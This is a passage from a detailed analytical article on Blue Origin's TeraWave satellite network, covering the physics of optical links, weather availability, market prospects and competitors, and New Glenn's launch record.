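Blue Origin says each MEO satellite can carry up to 6 Tbps, all of which can go to a single pair of ground terminals. The 128 satellites together could therefore carry at most 768 Tbps. Since the links are symmetrical, these figures should apply in each direction.

The network could reach this ceiling only if every satellite always had customers in view who wanted its full capacity, with clear sky at both ends of the connection. A satellite over the South Pacific would have few customers within reach. Data that crossed two MEO satellites would use capacity on both.

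### How a beam of light carries terabits

Engineers already send terabits per second through a single optical fiber by combining many lasers, each at a slightly different wavelength, and separating them with filters at the far end. The same technique works for a beam in space. The band that long-distance fiber uses most, from 1,530 to 1,565 nanometers, is 4.4 terahertz wide, almost a thousand times the width of TeraWave's Q/V-band downlink. Sixty wavelengths at 100 Gbps each, or 15 at 400 Gbps, would carry 6 Tbps and fit easily within that band. Spread over the whole band, 6 Tbps would require only 1.4 bits per second per hertz, while 144 Gbps in a single radio beam would require 32.

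Engineers use coherent detection to get 100 Gbps from one wavelength. A simple receiver measures only the light's brightness, but a coherent receiver also mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser. It uses the way the two waves reinforce and cancel each other to measure the signal's phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. If the sender uses four phases in each of two polarizations, every pulse carries four bits, so 25 billion pulses a second carry 100 Gbps. The mixing also lifts a faint signal above the noise of the receiver's electronics. The motion of a satellite at 8,000 km shifts the light's frequency by up to about 1.4 GHz, so the receiver has to keep retuning its laser to match.

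Bandwidth is therefore not the main difficulty. Enough light has to arrive, and even a laser beam spreads. Its width at the far end is roughly

*width* = *distance* × *wavelength* / *telescope diameter*

At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometers, a beam from a 10 cm telescope is about 8 meters wide after 530 km, 124 meters after 8,000 km and 375 meters after 24,200 km. With the same telescopes, the signal is about 230 times weaker after 8,000 km than after 530 km, and about 2,100 times weaker after 24,200 km, because the light covers an area that much larger.

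### Hitting a moving target

To keep a 124-meter beam on its target, a customer's terminal has to point to well within a thousandth of a degree, which is about the width of a small coin seen from more than a kilometer away. Caton and Bergin write that terminals would have to follow the satellites with "sub-degree accuracy", which is far too lenient. By their own figures, an error of 0.1 degrees at 8,000 km would move the beam about 14 km off target, more than 100 times the beam's width.

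The ground terminal also has to aim ahead of the satellite. Light takes 27 milliseconds to cross 8,000 km each way, and the satellite moves at about 5.3 km per second. A beam aimed at the satellite's apparent position would therefore miss by about 280 meters, more than two beam widths.

NASA's TBIRD, a laser payload the size of a tissue box, didn't need a steerable telescope because the whole spacecraft turned to aim the beam (Rojas 2026, *A 200 gigabit laser link beamed from a tissue box sized satellite*). A TeraWave satellite that joins two ground terminals has to point at both at once, so it needs at least two telescopes that it can steer separately, and more if it also serves satellites in low orbit. A customer who wants no interruption also needs two telescopes, so that one can find the next satellite while the other is still linked to the current one.

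### Getting through the air

Warm and cool pockets of air bend light by slightly different amounts, which makes stars twinkle and distorts a laser beam. A coherent receiver usually has to focus the light into an optical fiber whose core is about a hundredth of a millimeter across, and a distorted beam mostly misses the core. With adaptive optics, a sensor measures the distortion and a flexible mirror changes shape hundreds or thousands of times a second to cancel it.

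Cailabs, a French maker of optical ground stations, instead uses optics that sort the distorted light into simpler patterns and recombine them. African Wireless Communications' *SES to revolutionize future space networks and optical communications* (2025) compares the effect to adaptive glasses.

Turbulence disrupts an upward beam more than a downward one. The upward beam passes through the air first, so a small deflection there grows over the thousands of kilometers that follow, while the downward beam reaches the air only in its last few kilometers. The ground station can measure the distortion of the incoming light and shape its outgoing beam to compensate. The correction is imperfect because the station aims ahead of the satellite, so the two beams are about 35 cm apart at a height of 10 km and pass through partly different air.

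A rough calculation shows how much laser power 6 Tbps would take. The share of the transmitted light that the receiver collects is

*A*<sub>t</sub> *A*<sub>r</sub> / (*λd*)²

where *A*<sub>t</sub> and *A*<sub>r</sub> are the areas of the sending and receiving telescopes, *λ* is the wavelength and *d* the distance. A good coherent receiver needs about 10 photons per bit, or 8 millionths of a watt at 6 Tbps. The table assumes a 10 cm telescope on the satellite and a 60 cm one on the ground. It allows for the loss of nine tenths of the light to the air and the equipment, and supposes that turbulence makes the upward beam spread as if it came from a 10 cm telescope.

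| Satellite height | Beam width from a 10 cm telescope | Laser power for 6 Tbps down | Laser power for 6 Tbps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 km | 8 m | 0.02 W | 0.8 W |
| 8,000 km | 124 m | 5 W | 190 W |
| 24,200 km | 375 m | 49 W | 1,750 W |

These figures are for a satellite directly overhead. At 25 degrees above the horizon, a satellite in the 8,000 km shell is almost 10,500 km away, and the link needs about 70 percent more power.

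The downlink from 8,000 km looks manageable, but the uplink is much harder. For the highest shell, the uplink would need about as much power as a laser used to cut sheet metal. Widening the satellite's telescope to 30 cm would cut the uplink power to a ninth, or about 21 watts at 8,000 km and 195 watts at 24,200 km. However, the satellite's own beam would then be only 41 meters wide at 8,000 km, so the satellite would have to aim it three times as precisely. Sending 6 Tbps in both directions appears physically possible, but it would require large, precise and probably expensive equipment at both ends.

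### What lasers have achieved so far

TBIRD reached 200 Gbps from low orbit, a record when it flew, and its mission lasted two years. Each link lasted only while the satellite was above the ground station. At full speed, TBIRD would need four minutes to send 6 terabytes, which TeraWave is supposed to carry in eight seconds. TBIRD was fast only when sending data down to the ground.

Two-way links have been much slower. Via Satellite's *Kepler Demonstrates Space-to-Ground Laser Links* (May 2025) reported that Kepler Communications had connected one of its low-orbit satellites with a Cailabs station in Rennes, France. The link ran at 2.5 Gbps, the full rate of the standard that the US Space Development Agency sets for its military satellites. In *Demonstration of space development agency-compatible space-to-ground bi-directional optical links*, Lehec, Rabault and colleagues (2026) credit the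 satellite's laser terminal and Cailabs' optics for handling turbulence with making the link robust.

Cailabs' *SDA-Compatible Bidirectional Space-to-Ground Optical Link* (2026) also reports that data travelled both ways without errors for much of the satellite's pass, and that the equipment's design determines how much of a pass is usable. If a station takes 30 seconds to lock on to a low satellite, it loses an eighth of a four-minute pass. TeraWave's MEO satellites would stay in view much longer, so the same delay would take up a smaller share of each pass.

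Small satellites have also begun to use lasers. ERMIS-3, a Greek CubeSat, used a terminal from the Lithuanian company Astrolight to reach a ground station, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). *Lietuviškas lazerinis ryšys pirmą kartą veikia kosmose*, an article on the Lithuanian news site 15min, gives the terminal's speed as 1 Gbps. A consortium that includes SoftBank planned to launch a satellite into low orbit in 2026 with a two-way 10 Gbps link, according to Fierce Network's *Bezos’ Blue Origin plans new satellite network with enterprise focus*.

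ESA's *World-first gigabit-per-second laser link between aircraft and geostationary satellite* (2026) describes test flights from Nîmes in which a plane exchanged laser signals with a satellite about 36,000 km up, well beyond TeraWave's highest shell. The link carried 2.6 Gbps without errors. The plane had the advantage of flying above some of the densest air.

The closest precedent for TeraWave's MEO layer is a test by the satellite operator SES on November 4, 2026. Video messages featuring its chief executive, Adel Al-Saleh, traveled by laser between Cailabs' station in Rennes and a satellite built by the American startup K2 Space, according to Télésatellite's *SES teste une liaison laser sol-espace pour meoSphere depuis Rennes*. *Mynaric Demonstrates Bidirectional Space-to-Ground Optical Communications* (Faleti, 2026) reports that the link worked in both directions and used a CONDOR laser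 terminal from the German manufacturer Mynaric.

The test shows that a MEO mission can exchange data with the ground by laser, which matters more for TeraWave than another link from low orbit would. Its speed was far below a terabit per second, and Marchand (2025), in *SES to test Cailabs optical ground stations for next generation laser links*, puts this technology's limit at 10 Gbps. The distance the beam travelled is uncertain because K2 intended to operate the satellite at several altitudes, according to isstracker.pl's *SES orders 28 satellites from K2 Space for next-gen MEO network*. Télésatellite reports that SES now wants the links to last longer and run faster.

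| Link | Orbit | Speed | 6 Tbps is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBIRD | LEO | 200 Gbps, down only | 30 times |
| Kepler and Cailabs | LEO | 2.5 Gbps, both ways | 2,400 times |
| Astrolight on ERMIS-3 | LEO | 1 Gbps | 6,000 times |
| Aircraft over Nîmes | Geostationary | 2.6 Gbps | 2,300 times |
| SES, K2 Space and Cailabs | MEO mission | Up to 10 Gbps, both ways | At least 600 times |

Comparing speeds alone understates the gap between TeraWave and TBIRD, because TeraWave's beam also has to travel about 15 times as far. With TBIRD's telescopes, sending 6 Tbps over 8,000 km would take 30 times the laser power for the higher speed and 230 times for the longer distance, or almost 7,000 times in total. Larger telescopes could make up much of the difference, since a telescope five times as wide concentrates the beam 25 times as strongly. The aircraft link was slow, but it is closer to TeraWave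 in the power needed. With the same telescopes, raising its speed to 6 Tbps and shortening it to 8,000 km would take only about 100 times the power.

Researchers have already reached terabit speeds through open air between stations on the ground. A team from the German Aerospace Center and its partners reported 13.16 Tbps across 10.45 km in 2019. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich and their partners reported almost 1 Tbps on a single wavelength across 53 km, from the Jungfraujoch research station in the Alps to the area of Bern, using adaptive optics to correct for turbulence. These experiments are good evidence that the atmosphere doesn't prevent terabit speeds, since a beam close to the ground crosses more turbulent air than most satellite links do. But the terminals were stationary, and the light had not spread over thousands of kilometers.

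Nobody in the table has combined that speed with a distant, moving satellite. Blue Origin's release mentions no test satellites before the first launches in late 2027. SES plans to fly test missions with increasingly complex payloads over three years before fully deploying meoSphere, its next MEO network, at about 8,000 km (SES, 2026). According to TelecomTV's *SES taps K2 Space to accelerate next-gen MEO satellite network, meoSphere*, meoSphere's satellites would relay up to 100 Gbps by laser once deployed. That is one sixtieth of the speed Blue Origin promises.

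### Clouds and spare sites

More laser power hardly helps against clouds. An ordinary gray overcast might let one part in 500 million of a laser beam through unscattered. If the clouds are broken, a terminal can look for another satellite through a gap, and on average it would have 16 or more MEO satellites to choose from. If the cloud layer is unbroken, the only remedy is to use a station somewhere else.

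Suppose each site has a clear line to a satellite 60 percent of the time, and the weather at each site is independent of the weather at the others. The chance that all *n* sites are cloudy is 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one is clear is 1 − 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>. With five sites, that is 99.0 percent. A link between two ground stations needs clear sky at both ends, so with five sites at each end, the chance of a clear link is 0.990 × 0.990, or 98.0 percent.

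| Sites at each end | One end clear | Both ends clear | Link down per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 5,606 hours |
| 2 | 84% | 70.6% | 2,579 hours |
| 3 | 93.6% | 87.6% | 1,085 hours |
| 5 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 178 hours |
| 8 | 99.93% | 99.87% | 11.5 hours |
| 9 | 99.97% | 99.95% | 4.6 hours |

One end of the link reaches 99.9 percent availability with eight sites. For the whole link to reach 99.9 percent, each end needs nine, or 18 in all. The number depends heavily on climate: one end needs only four sites in a desert where the sky is clear 85 percent of the time, but 20 where it is clear 30 percent of the time.

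Neighboring sites don't have independent weather, because a single storm system can cover more than 1,000 km. Suppose one system covers every site in a region for 5 percent of the year, and each site is clear 60 percent of the time overall. Availability at that end can't exceed 95 percent, however many stations Blue Origin builds there. Dividing the stations between two regions with separate weather raises the limit to 99.75 percent, which is still too low. Three stations in each of three regions would just reach 99.9 percent. In this example, correlated weather raises the number of stations needed from eight to nine and forces Blue Origin to place them far apart.

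The stations need fiber to carry data to the customer from whichever one has clear sky. That fiber must handle up to 6 Tbps over hundreds of kilometers, and it must either exist already or be cheap enough to build. Yet Blue Origin is aiming TeraWave mainly at places that lack a second fiber route. A customer there could put a laser terminal on its own roof, but without a spare site it would have to accept the local weather. If each end had clear sky 60 percent of the time, independently of the other, the link would work about 36 percent of the time. If every MEO satellite served such a pair, average capacity would be about 276 Tbps, compared with the 768 Tbps ceiling.

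Caton and Bergin suggest placing terminals in regions with clear weather and using the radio links from low orbit as a fallback. The radio links would keep a customer connected except in heavy rain, but more slowly. A transfer that takes one hour by laser would take almost 42 hours by radio at 144 Gbps.

Cloud is a smaller obstacle when the MEO layer carries traffic for radio customers, who don't need clear sky themselves. A satellite at 8,000 km can use ground stations up to about 4,600 km from the point directly below it, so Blue Origin could choose sunny places that already have plenty of fiber.

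### How much of the Earth could have 6 Tbps

Blue Origin promises up to 6 Tbps "anywhere on Earth". The orbits could put a MEO satellite within view of every site, and "up to" allows for interruptions, but customers in cloudy places without long-distance fiber could not rely on getting that speed. A site with clear skies 30 percent of the time would have its laser link at most 30 percent of the time, no matter how many stations were at the other end.

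Elsewhere in its release, Blue Origin describes a narrower service, with "ultra-high-throughput links between global hubs" and slower connections for users spread around the world. A hub is likely to have fiber to several distant stations, so the fastest service would be most dependable between places that are already well connected. There, it could add a route that doesn't share the risks of an undersea cable.

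Radiation limits the satellites' lifespan but not their coverage. Charged particles around the Earth form two main belts, and TeraWave's MEO shells extend from near the inner belt into the outer one. GPS satellites have operated at about 20,200 km for decades, and SES has operated satellites at 8,000 km, so engineers know how to build satellites that survive there. High-speed laser links make this harder because they rely on modern signal-processing chips, which radiation can damage or disrupt, and on fiber amplifiers, whose glass slowly darkens under radiation. Blue Origin would have to add shielding and spare parts, test the equipment for longer or replace satellites more often.

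The K2 satellite that SES used in November was designed partly to test how well such a spacecraft survives in MEO. A few months in orbit can reveal early faults, but not whether the equipment will last for years. Electrical power should be less of a concern. K2's design supplies 20 kilowatts, according to TelecomTV. A satellite would need 30 modems of 400 Gbps each to decode and resend 6 Tbps at both of its ground links. Together they would use roughly 600 watts if they were as efficient as modems made for fiber.

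### The case for trying

In an article reprinted by ISS Tracker, Thépaut of Novaspace argues that the design would be a real advance if it worked. He points out that one 6 Tbps laser link has more capacity than most satellite networks outside geostationary orbit can sell in total. Operators have mostly used satellites where ground connections are missing, but Thépaut thinks links this fast could instead add substantial capacity to existing ground networks. He also says that laser links to the ground remain largely unproven at scale, particularly for customers' terminals.

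A single TeraWave link at full speed would carry as much as 600 of the fastest links on SES's current satellites, so it could be valuable even if clouds often interrupted it, provided that the customer's data could wait. Henry of Quilty Space told Via Satellite that TeraWave could offer "fiber in the sky" if Blue Origin built it as described, but that very fast optical terminals had not been proven outside limited demonstrations. Carlos Placido, an independent adviser, thought that Blue Origin's investment could help the whole industry make laser links to the ground practical sooner, since other operators are working on the same problems.

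## Customers, rivals and the comparison with fiber

In its FCC application, Blue Origin said TeraWave would serve government agencies and industries including aviation, defense and manufacturing, according to Via Satellite. Blue Origin also cited the growing traffic between data centers and argued that even a short outage can make a mission fail, endanger people or cost a company money.

Blue Origin made the argument about outages most fully for governments. The company wrote that losing communications can disrupt military command and humanitarian aid, in a passage Saha quotes in *Blue Origin steps into the spotlight with a 6 Tbps space network*. It promised that TeraWave would keep working when cables on land or under the sea are "unavailable, degraded, or deliberately denied", for example if an enemy cut them.

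More traffic between data centers doesn't by itself create demand for satellites. Much of it runs between places that already have plenty of fiber, where operators can often add capacity by installing faster equipment at the ends of a cable. The argument about outages is stronger for customers who can't afford a second fiber route, since a single accident can cut both a cable and its spare if they share a trench.

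### The limit of about 100,000 sites

Blue Origin intends to serve at most about 100,000 business and government sites, to avoid congestion, according to the article that ISS Tracker reprinted. SpaceNews had earlier reported a limit of about 100,000 customers, which could mean a much larger network, since a single customer, such as a bank with 500 branches, can have many sites. SatNews wrote that the limit applies to the initial user base, so Blue Origin might raise it later.

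A limit on the number of customers makes sense for a company that sells reserved capacity. A home internet provider can sell the same capacity to many households because they rarely all use it at once, and speeds drop when they do. If each TeraWave customer has a reserved speed, Blue Origin must keep that capacity free even when the customer isn't using it.

If the MEO layer's total capacity of 768 Tbps were divided equally among 100,000 sites, each would get 7.7 Gbps, far below the maximum of 144 Gbps. Traffic that bypasses the MEO layer would raise the average, while cloud and empty ocean would lower it. Two data centers that reserved a satellite's full 6 Tbps would take the average share of almost 800 sites.

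Each customer would also have to pay a lot. Every $10 billion Blue Origin spends on the network would come to $100,000 per site, or $20,000 a year if the satellites last five years. Starlink, by contrast, can spread its costs over more than 13 million subscribers.

Alizée Acket-Goemaere of the consultancy McKinsey told Via Satellite that there are roughly 100,000 "off-site enterprises" worldwide, in industries such as farming, logistics, mining, construction and energy. That is about as many customers as TeraWave is designed to serve, but many of these companies may need little data, and other satellite operators will compete for them. Blue Origin would probably also need governments, data centers and companies with several sites to fill the network.

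### How 6 Tbps compares with a cable

Google's Dunant cable, which opened between Virginia and France in 2021, can carry about 250 Tbps over 12 fiber pairs. In 2025, Amazon announced Fastnet, a cable between Maryland and Ireland that is due to start operating in 2028 with a capacity of more than 320 Tbps.

On land, the American carrier Lumen sent 1.2 Tbps on a single wavelength between Denver and Dallas in a trial with the equipment maker Ciena, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network*. About 20 such wavelengths would fit in the band that long-distance fiber uses most, so one pair of fibers could carry about 24 Tbps. A land cable can contain hundreds of pairs.

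| Link | Capacity | Compared with one MEO satellite |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWave radio link to one customer | 0.144 Tbps | 1/42 |
| One wavelength, Denver to Dallas | 1.2 Tbps | 1/5 |
| One TeraWave MEO satellite | 6 Tbps | 1 |
| One pair of fibers on land | About 24 Tbps | 4 times |
| Dunant cable | 250 Tbps | 42 times |
| Fastnet cable (planned) | Over 320 Tbps | Over 53 times |
| All 128 TeraWave MEO satellites | 768 Tbps | 128 times |

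The whole MEO layer could therefore carry about as much as three Dunant cables, but Blue Origin could not use all that capacity on one route. On average, about five to 12 satellites would be usable from both New York and London at any given time, depending on their altitude. If they all served only that route and the sky was clear, they would provide roughly 30 to 70 Tbps, less than a third of Dunant's capacity.

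### Replacing fiber

TeraWave is unlikely to replace fiber where it already exists. Fiber has more capacity and usually less delay, and clouds don't affect it. Blue Origin doesn't claim that TeraWave will replace fiber for hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the largest data centers. Thépaut of Novaspace said in the ISS Tracker article that he doesn't expect it to.

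### Backing up fiber

Backup is the more convincing use, partly because a backup doesn't have to be very reliable. The table shows how long a customer would have no connection at all if its fiber worked 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently of the satellite link.

| Availability of the satellite backup | Time per year with neither link |
|---|---|
| No backup | 8.8 hours |
| 36% (laser, one site at each end, clear sky 60% of the time) | 5.6 hours |
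| 90% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 32 seconds |

This partly answers Thépaut's objection that TeraWave's customers can't tolerate failures, yet bad weather interrupts its links. The objection holds if TeraWave is a customer's only connection, but as a second connection, a radio link that works 99 percent of the time would remove almost all of the outages in this example. The benefit shrinks if both links fail together, as when a storm floods a cable route and blocks the radio signal.

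If the Dunant cable broke, a single satellite could replace only 2.4 percent of its capacity, so its owner would have to choose which traffic to save. A hospital group or ministry that needs 10 Gbps could keep all its traffic moving. TeraWave therefore suits individual customers better than it suits the owners of large cables.

The price could still be a problem, because a customer that uses a backup for nine hours a year would pay for capacity that sits idle the rest of the time. Blue Origin could lower the price by selling the same backup capacity to several customers whose cables seldom fail together. But then the capacity would no longer be reserved for any one customer, and a break in one major undersea cable could make them all need it at once.

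Blue Origin told Saha that customers could adjust their speed as their needs or the "availability of terrestrial connections" changed. That would be useful when a fiber connection fails, but the company hasn't explained how it would guarantee the extra speed while still providing what other customers have reserved.

### Reaching places without fiber

Mines, oil fields and military bases without fiber have a clear reason to buy a satellite connection, but few need TeraWave's top speeds. A mine with 1,000 video cameras, each sending 5 megabits per second, would need 5 Gbps. That is more than Amazon Leo's largest terminal can send, but within the 10 Gbps limit of SES's O3b mPOWER.

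TeraWave would stand out at sites that need tens of Gbps or more. Thépaut mentions edge data centers, small facilities close to the people or machines they serve. He also notes that data centers have not been major satellite customers in the past. They may have avoided satellites because the links were too slow, or because operators tend to build data centers where there is fiber. TeraWave would change only the speed of the links.

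### What analysts and rivals think

Thépaut is the most optimistic of the analysts about the market. He thinks Blue Origin is "targeting an entirely new, largely untapped market", because Starlink, Amazon Leo, OneWeb and Lightspeed rely on fairly cheap terminals and TeraWave's would be large and expensive. But he also told Via Satellite that planned satellite networks will have far more capacity than existing customers need, even in his firm's most optimistic projections, so TeraWave's success would depend on customers who don't buy satellite capacity today.

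Carlos Placido, an independent adviser, expects demand to grow if prices fall. Daniel Welch of Valour Consultancy thinks there is room for only two or three networks of TeraWave's size. Caleb Henry of Quilty Space calls TeraWave "a paper constellation" and doesn't expect many of its satellites to be in orbit before the 2030s, by which time rivals may be faster too.

Armand Musey, founder of the advisory firm Summit Ridge Group, said in the ISS Tracker article, "I am not convinced it's real." His main reason was a shortage of rockets, so he doubted Blue Origin's ability to build the network rather than demand for the service.

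The same article includes reactions from four satellite operators, each with something to gain from its answer.

- **SES** has the most to lose, because Thépaut considers O3b mPOWER the closest competitor to TeraWave. Carmel Ortiz, who runs SES's MEO programs, said the plan was "validating" and "doesn't scare us". SES is trying to sell its own next MEO network and benefits if customers see the orbit as promising.
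- **Telesat** designed its low-orbit Lightspeed network for businesses and governments. Manik Vinnakota, the Telesat vice president, admitted that TeraWave could compete directly with it for some uses. He also suggested uses that Telesat doesn't serve, such as backup when undersea cables break and extra links for data centers with little room for antennas.
- **Eutelsat** already has more than 600 OneWeb satellites in orbit. Its spokesperson, Joanna Darlington, said that some announced networks rely on unproven technology and are years from service. She also presented Eutelsat as a European choice for governments that don't want to depend on American companies.
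- **Rivada** has yet to deploy its planned network, Outernet. Its spokesperson, Brian Carney, took TeraWave as a sign of "strong and growing demand" for business connections from low orbit, which is what a company in search of investors and customers would like to be true.

Vinnakota's remarks are the most informative, since he had little to gain by naming TeraWave as a possible competitor. Carney's inference is weak because Blue Origin's decision to build a network shows only that the company expects demand. Darlington's point about sovereignty applies whether or not TeraWave works, because a European defense ministry might refuse an American network however fast it is. Such a refusal would shrink the government market that Blue Origin hopes to serve.

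Thépaut thinks TeraWave could also take some high-end customers from OneWeb and Lightspeed, which already compete with Starlink. This qualifies his view that the market is new, because TeraWave might win these networks' most valuable contracts even if it competes little with them for ordinary connections.

### The relation to Amazon Leo

Blue Origin spokesperson Stephanie Plucinsky said that "TeraWave will not be competing with Amazon Leo." The two networks do differ in speed and intended number of customers. Placido thinks Leo will mostly provide the last stretch of a connection to a home or office, and TeraWave the larger links between local networks and the core of the internet. On this view, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), could become a TeraWave customer.

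But both companies want to sell to businesses and governments. Amazon plans private connections from Leo terminals straight to AWS, and Analysys Mason's *Amazon Leo and TeraWave could fast track the next big space market* describes Leo as "built for far more than consumer access". The two will probably compete most for customers who want about 1 Gbps, the download speed Leo's largest terminal is meant to offer. A company that needs 50 Gbps could not get it from one Leo terminal, and a shop that needs 0.1 Gbps would have little use for TeraWave. Plucinsky's statement is therefore roughly right for customers with very high or very low speed needs, but doubtful for those in between.

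Tim Farrar, a satellite communications consultant, argues that TeraWave and Amazon's Leo network should eventually merge. Amazon has no rockets of its own, so it pays full price for launches, while SpaceX launches Starlink at cost. If Amazon spun Leo off to Blue Origin, one company would own the rockets and both networks. It could also sell a customer a cheap Leo terminal for each small office and a TeraWave link for headquarters.

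This is harder because Bezos owns all of Blue Origin, while Amazon is a public company whose other shareholders could object if it sold Leo to him too cheaply. Microsoft and Google might also be more willing to buy from a separate TeraWave, since they compete with AWS and may not want to depend on an Amazon network. Google is already willing to buy from Blue Origin. In November 2026 it ordered a New Glenn launch for its Project Suncatcher satellites, as Jewett reported in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (2026).

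Amazon and Blue Origin have so far kept their networks separate. *Amazon Hits 1,000 Sat Milestone; Blue Origin Bolsters Sat Manufacturing* (Jewett, 2026) still described separate plans in October. *Amazon Leo commits to Blue Origin launches, builds new satellite factory* (Telecompaper) reported that Amazon ordered 120 New Glenn launches in December, along with plans for a new satellite factory. Amazon would be less likely to build a factory for its network if it were about to hand that network over, although the factory could be part of a later sale.

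Musey argued that Amazon would object to a second Bezos network competing with it for rockets and customers, so if it didn't object, it probably didn't think TeraWave was real. The order fits his argument because it ties Amazon more closely to Blue Origin. But Amazon may instead believe that its contract protects its place in the launch schedule, or that the two networks will serve different customers.

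### Customers, prices and competition since January

Blue Origin does not appear to have announced a customer or a price for TeraWave by early December 2026. The NASA communications contract it won in September, worth up to $700 million, is for a relay satellite at Mars (Boyle, *Blue Ring for a Red Planet*, 2026).

TeraWave's lack of customers isn't yet a sign of failure, since the first launch is planned for late 2027. But large customers sometimes commit early. Amazon announced a partnership with the American phone company Verizon in 2021, two years before it launched its first test satellites. A similar agreement would be the best evidence so far of demand for TeraWave.

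Interest in military use also still comes mostly from Blue Origin, and no military contract for TeraWave has come to light. Via Satellite's *Focus on Defense* noted that Blue Origin left defense out of its press release but made it a key market in its FCC application. The newsletter expected TeraWave to compete with Starshield, the government version of Starlink. In December 2025, Blue Origin hired Tory Bruno, the former head of the rocket company United Launch Alliance, to lead its national security business. Armed forces might value the MEO lasers because a beam about 100 meters wide is hard to intercept or jam.

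The price of Starlink's Community Gateway, a service for internet providers and whole towns, is a rough guide to what very fast satellite service has cost. In 2023 SpaceX advertised it at $75,000 a month per Gbps plus $1.25 million up front. At that monthly rate, 144 Gbps would cost $10.8 million a month. Few customers could justify paying that much for a backup connection, so Blue Origin would probably have to charge far less per Gbps.

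The prices and speeds of TeraWave's competitors are unlikely to stay the same. SpaceX's planned terabit-level Starlink satellites should make its service faster, though many users would share each satellite's capacity. Amazon's 120 additional launches could carry about 5,000 satellites. Neenan reports that these will support broadband and a planned service that connects directly to mobile devices.

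## Building and launching the satellites

New Glenn had flown only three times by early December 2026. Its first stage, or booster, has seven BE-4 engines and flies back for a landing after each launch. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin raises $10B+ in first outside funding round* that Blue Origin designed the booster to fly at least 25 times and that the rocket can carry up to 45 metric tons. The upper stage takes the satellites the rest of the way to orbit and flies only once.

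### New Glenn's record

| Date | Mission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | First flight | Payload reached orbit, but the booster did not land |
| November 13, 2025 | ESCAPADE, two NASA probes bound for Mars | Success, and the booster landed |
| April 19, 2026 | BlueBird 7, a satellite for AST SpaceMobile | Satellite ended up too low to save |
| May 28, 2026 | Engine test before the fourth flight | Rocket exploded on the launch pad |

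On the first flight, the booster could not restart its engines to slow down on the way back, according to Ex Terra JSC's *FAA Closes New Glenn Mishap Investigation*. The loss of the booster did not affect the payload.

In April 2026, New Glenn failed to put the BlueBird 7 satellite into its planned orbit. The rocket's upper stage had to fire twice, and one of its engines produced too little thrust on the second burn, Dave Limp wrote in a post quoted by The Space Review. The resulting orbit was too low for the satellite's small electric thrusters to raise, so AST SpaceMobile gave up the satellite.

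The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the US, grounded New Glenn. The final accident report found that a leak of very cold fluid had frozen a hydraulic line, according to ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure*. Blue Origin listed nine corrective actions, and the FAA cleared the rocket to fly again in May. Some people had feared the grounding would last several months, the Miami Herald reported.

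The same fault would cost much more on a TeraWave flight. AST SpaceMobile lost one satellite, but Blue Origin might lose several dozen.

### The explosion in May

Blue Origin was preparing to launch 48 Amazon Leo satellites as soon as June 4. On May 28 it carried out a static fire, a test in which the engines run while the rocket stays fixed to the pad. The rocket exploded at Launch Complex 36 in Cape Canaveral, Florida, the company's only site for orbital launches. Nobody was hurt.

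The blast wrecked the machine that carries the rocket to the pad and raises it. It also brought down a lightning tower and damaged the base of the large service gantry, but a nearby processing hangar survived, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026). Ars Technica's *Blue Origin has set a very aggressive return-to-flight timeline* (2026) reported that the propellant tanks and water tower were also in good shape. Limp called this good luck because new tanks take a long time to obtain.

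It is unclear whether Amazon lost its satellites. Deutscher writes that they were aboard. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* appears to report the same, but its wording ("but the payload was atop the rocket") makes more sense if a "not" is missing.

More than two months after the explosion, Limp traced it to the main oxygen valve on one of the BE-4 engines. Engineers confirmed this by inspecting recovered parts. Blue Origin could fix the problem with a small change to the valve on existing engines, including those for the Vulcan rocket.

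Repairing the pad has taken longer. Instead of restoring the old layout, Blue Origin chose what Limp called a hybrid of horizontal and vertical, according to Xinhua's *Blue Origin to adopt new launch approach* (2026). He said the new layout would also allow more frequent launches. In June he promised a flight before the end of 2026. By November, slow repairs had pushed the date into 2027, according to Washenko's *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026). Blue Origin now aims to fly by the end of January.

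New Glenn has therefore not flown since April, but Blue Origin has kept building parts. On December 4 it reported a successful upper-stage test at NASA's Stennis Space Center, with another stage waiting there and 11 in production, according to GeekRadar's *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (2026). Testing stages at Stennis leaves the launch pad free for missions.

The failures in April and May had different causes, one in the upper stage and one in a booster engine. Both seem fixable, but the rocket has flown too few times for anyone to know how many other faults remain.

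### Who else needs the rocket

Amazon is the largest customer, and none of its first 24 launches has taken place. It added 120 more in December 2026. Of these, 50 will use the current rocket, called the 7×2 after the number of engines on each stage, and 70 will use a larger version, the 9×4.

The 9×4 has not flown. Deutscher reports that it will carry about 70 tons, 55 percent more than the current rocket, while *Amazon Secures 120 Launches from Blue Origin for Leo Network* (Jack C., 2026) describes its capacity as nearly double. Amazon's figures are closer to Deutscher's. Amazon says a reusable 9×4 could carry the equivalent of more than 70 of its first-generation satellites (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Buys 120 Blue Origin Rocket Launches*), about 46 percent more than the 48 Amazon had planned to put on the current rocket.

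Blue Origin is building a second pad in Florida for its larger rocket, the 9×4. The company could also use the 9×4 for TeraWave, but it would first have to finish the rocket, the pad and a new assembly building. Amazon's contract includes dedicated launch infrastructure, and it is unclear how much of that Blue Origin could use for its own satellites.

NASA needs its New Glenn launches sooner than Amazon needs those in its new order. Blue Origin's first Blue Moon Mark 1 cargo lander should fly in the first quarter of 2027, with three more to follow. NASA also wants New Glenn to put a larger Mark 2 lander into low orbit for Artemis III, a crewed test flight planned for no earlier than mid-2027. Up to five more launches would then support an uncrewed lunar landing, which Jack C. says NASA hopes for by the start of 2028.

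AST SpaceMobile wants to launch its satellites eight at a time on New Glenn, compared with three on SpaceX's Falcon 9. In April 2025 the US Space Force gave Blue Origin a contract worth about $2.4 billion for an expected seven national security missions. Google has also ordered one launch for 2029.

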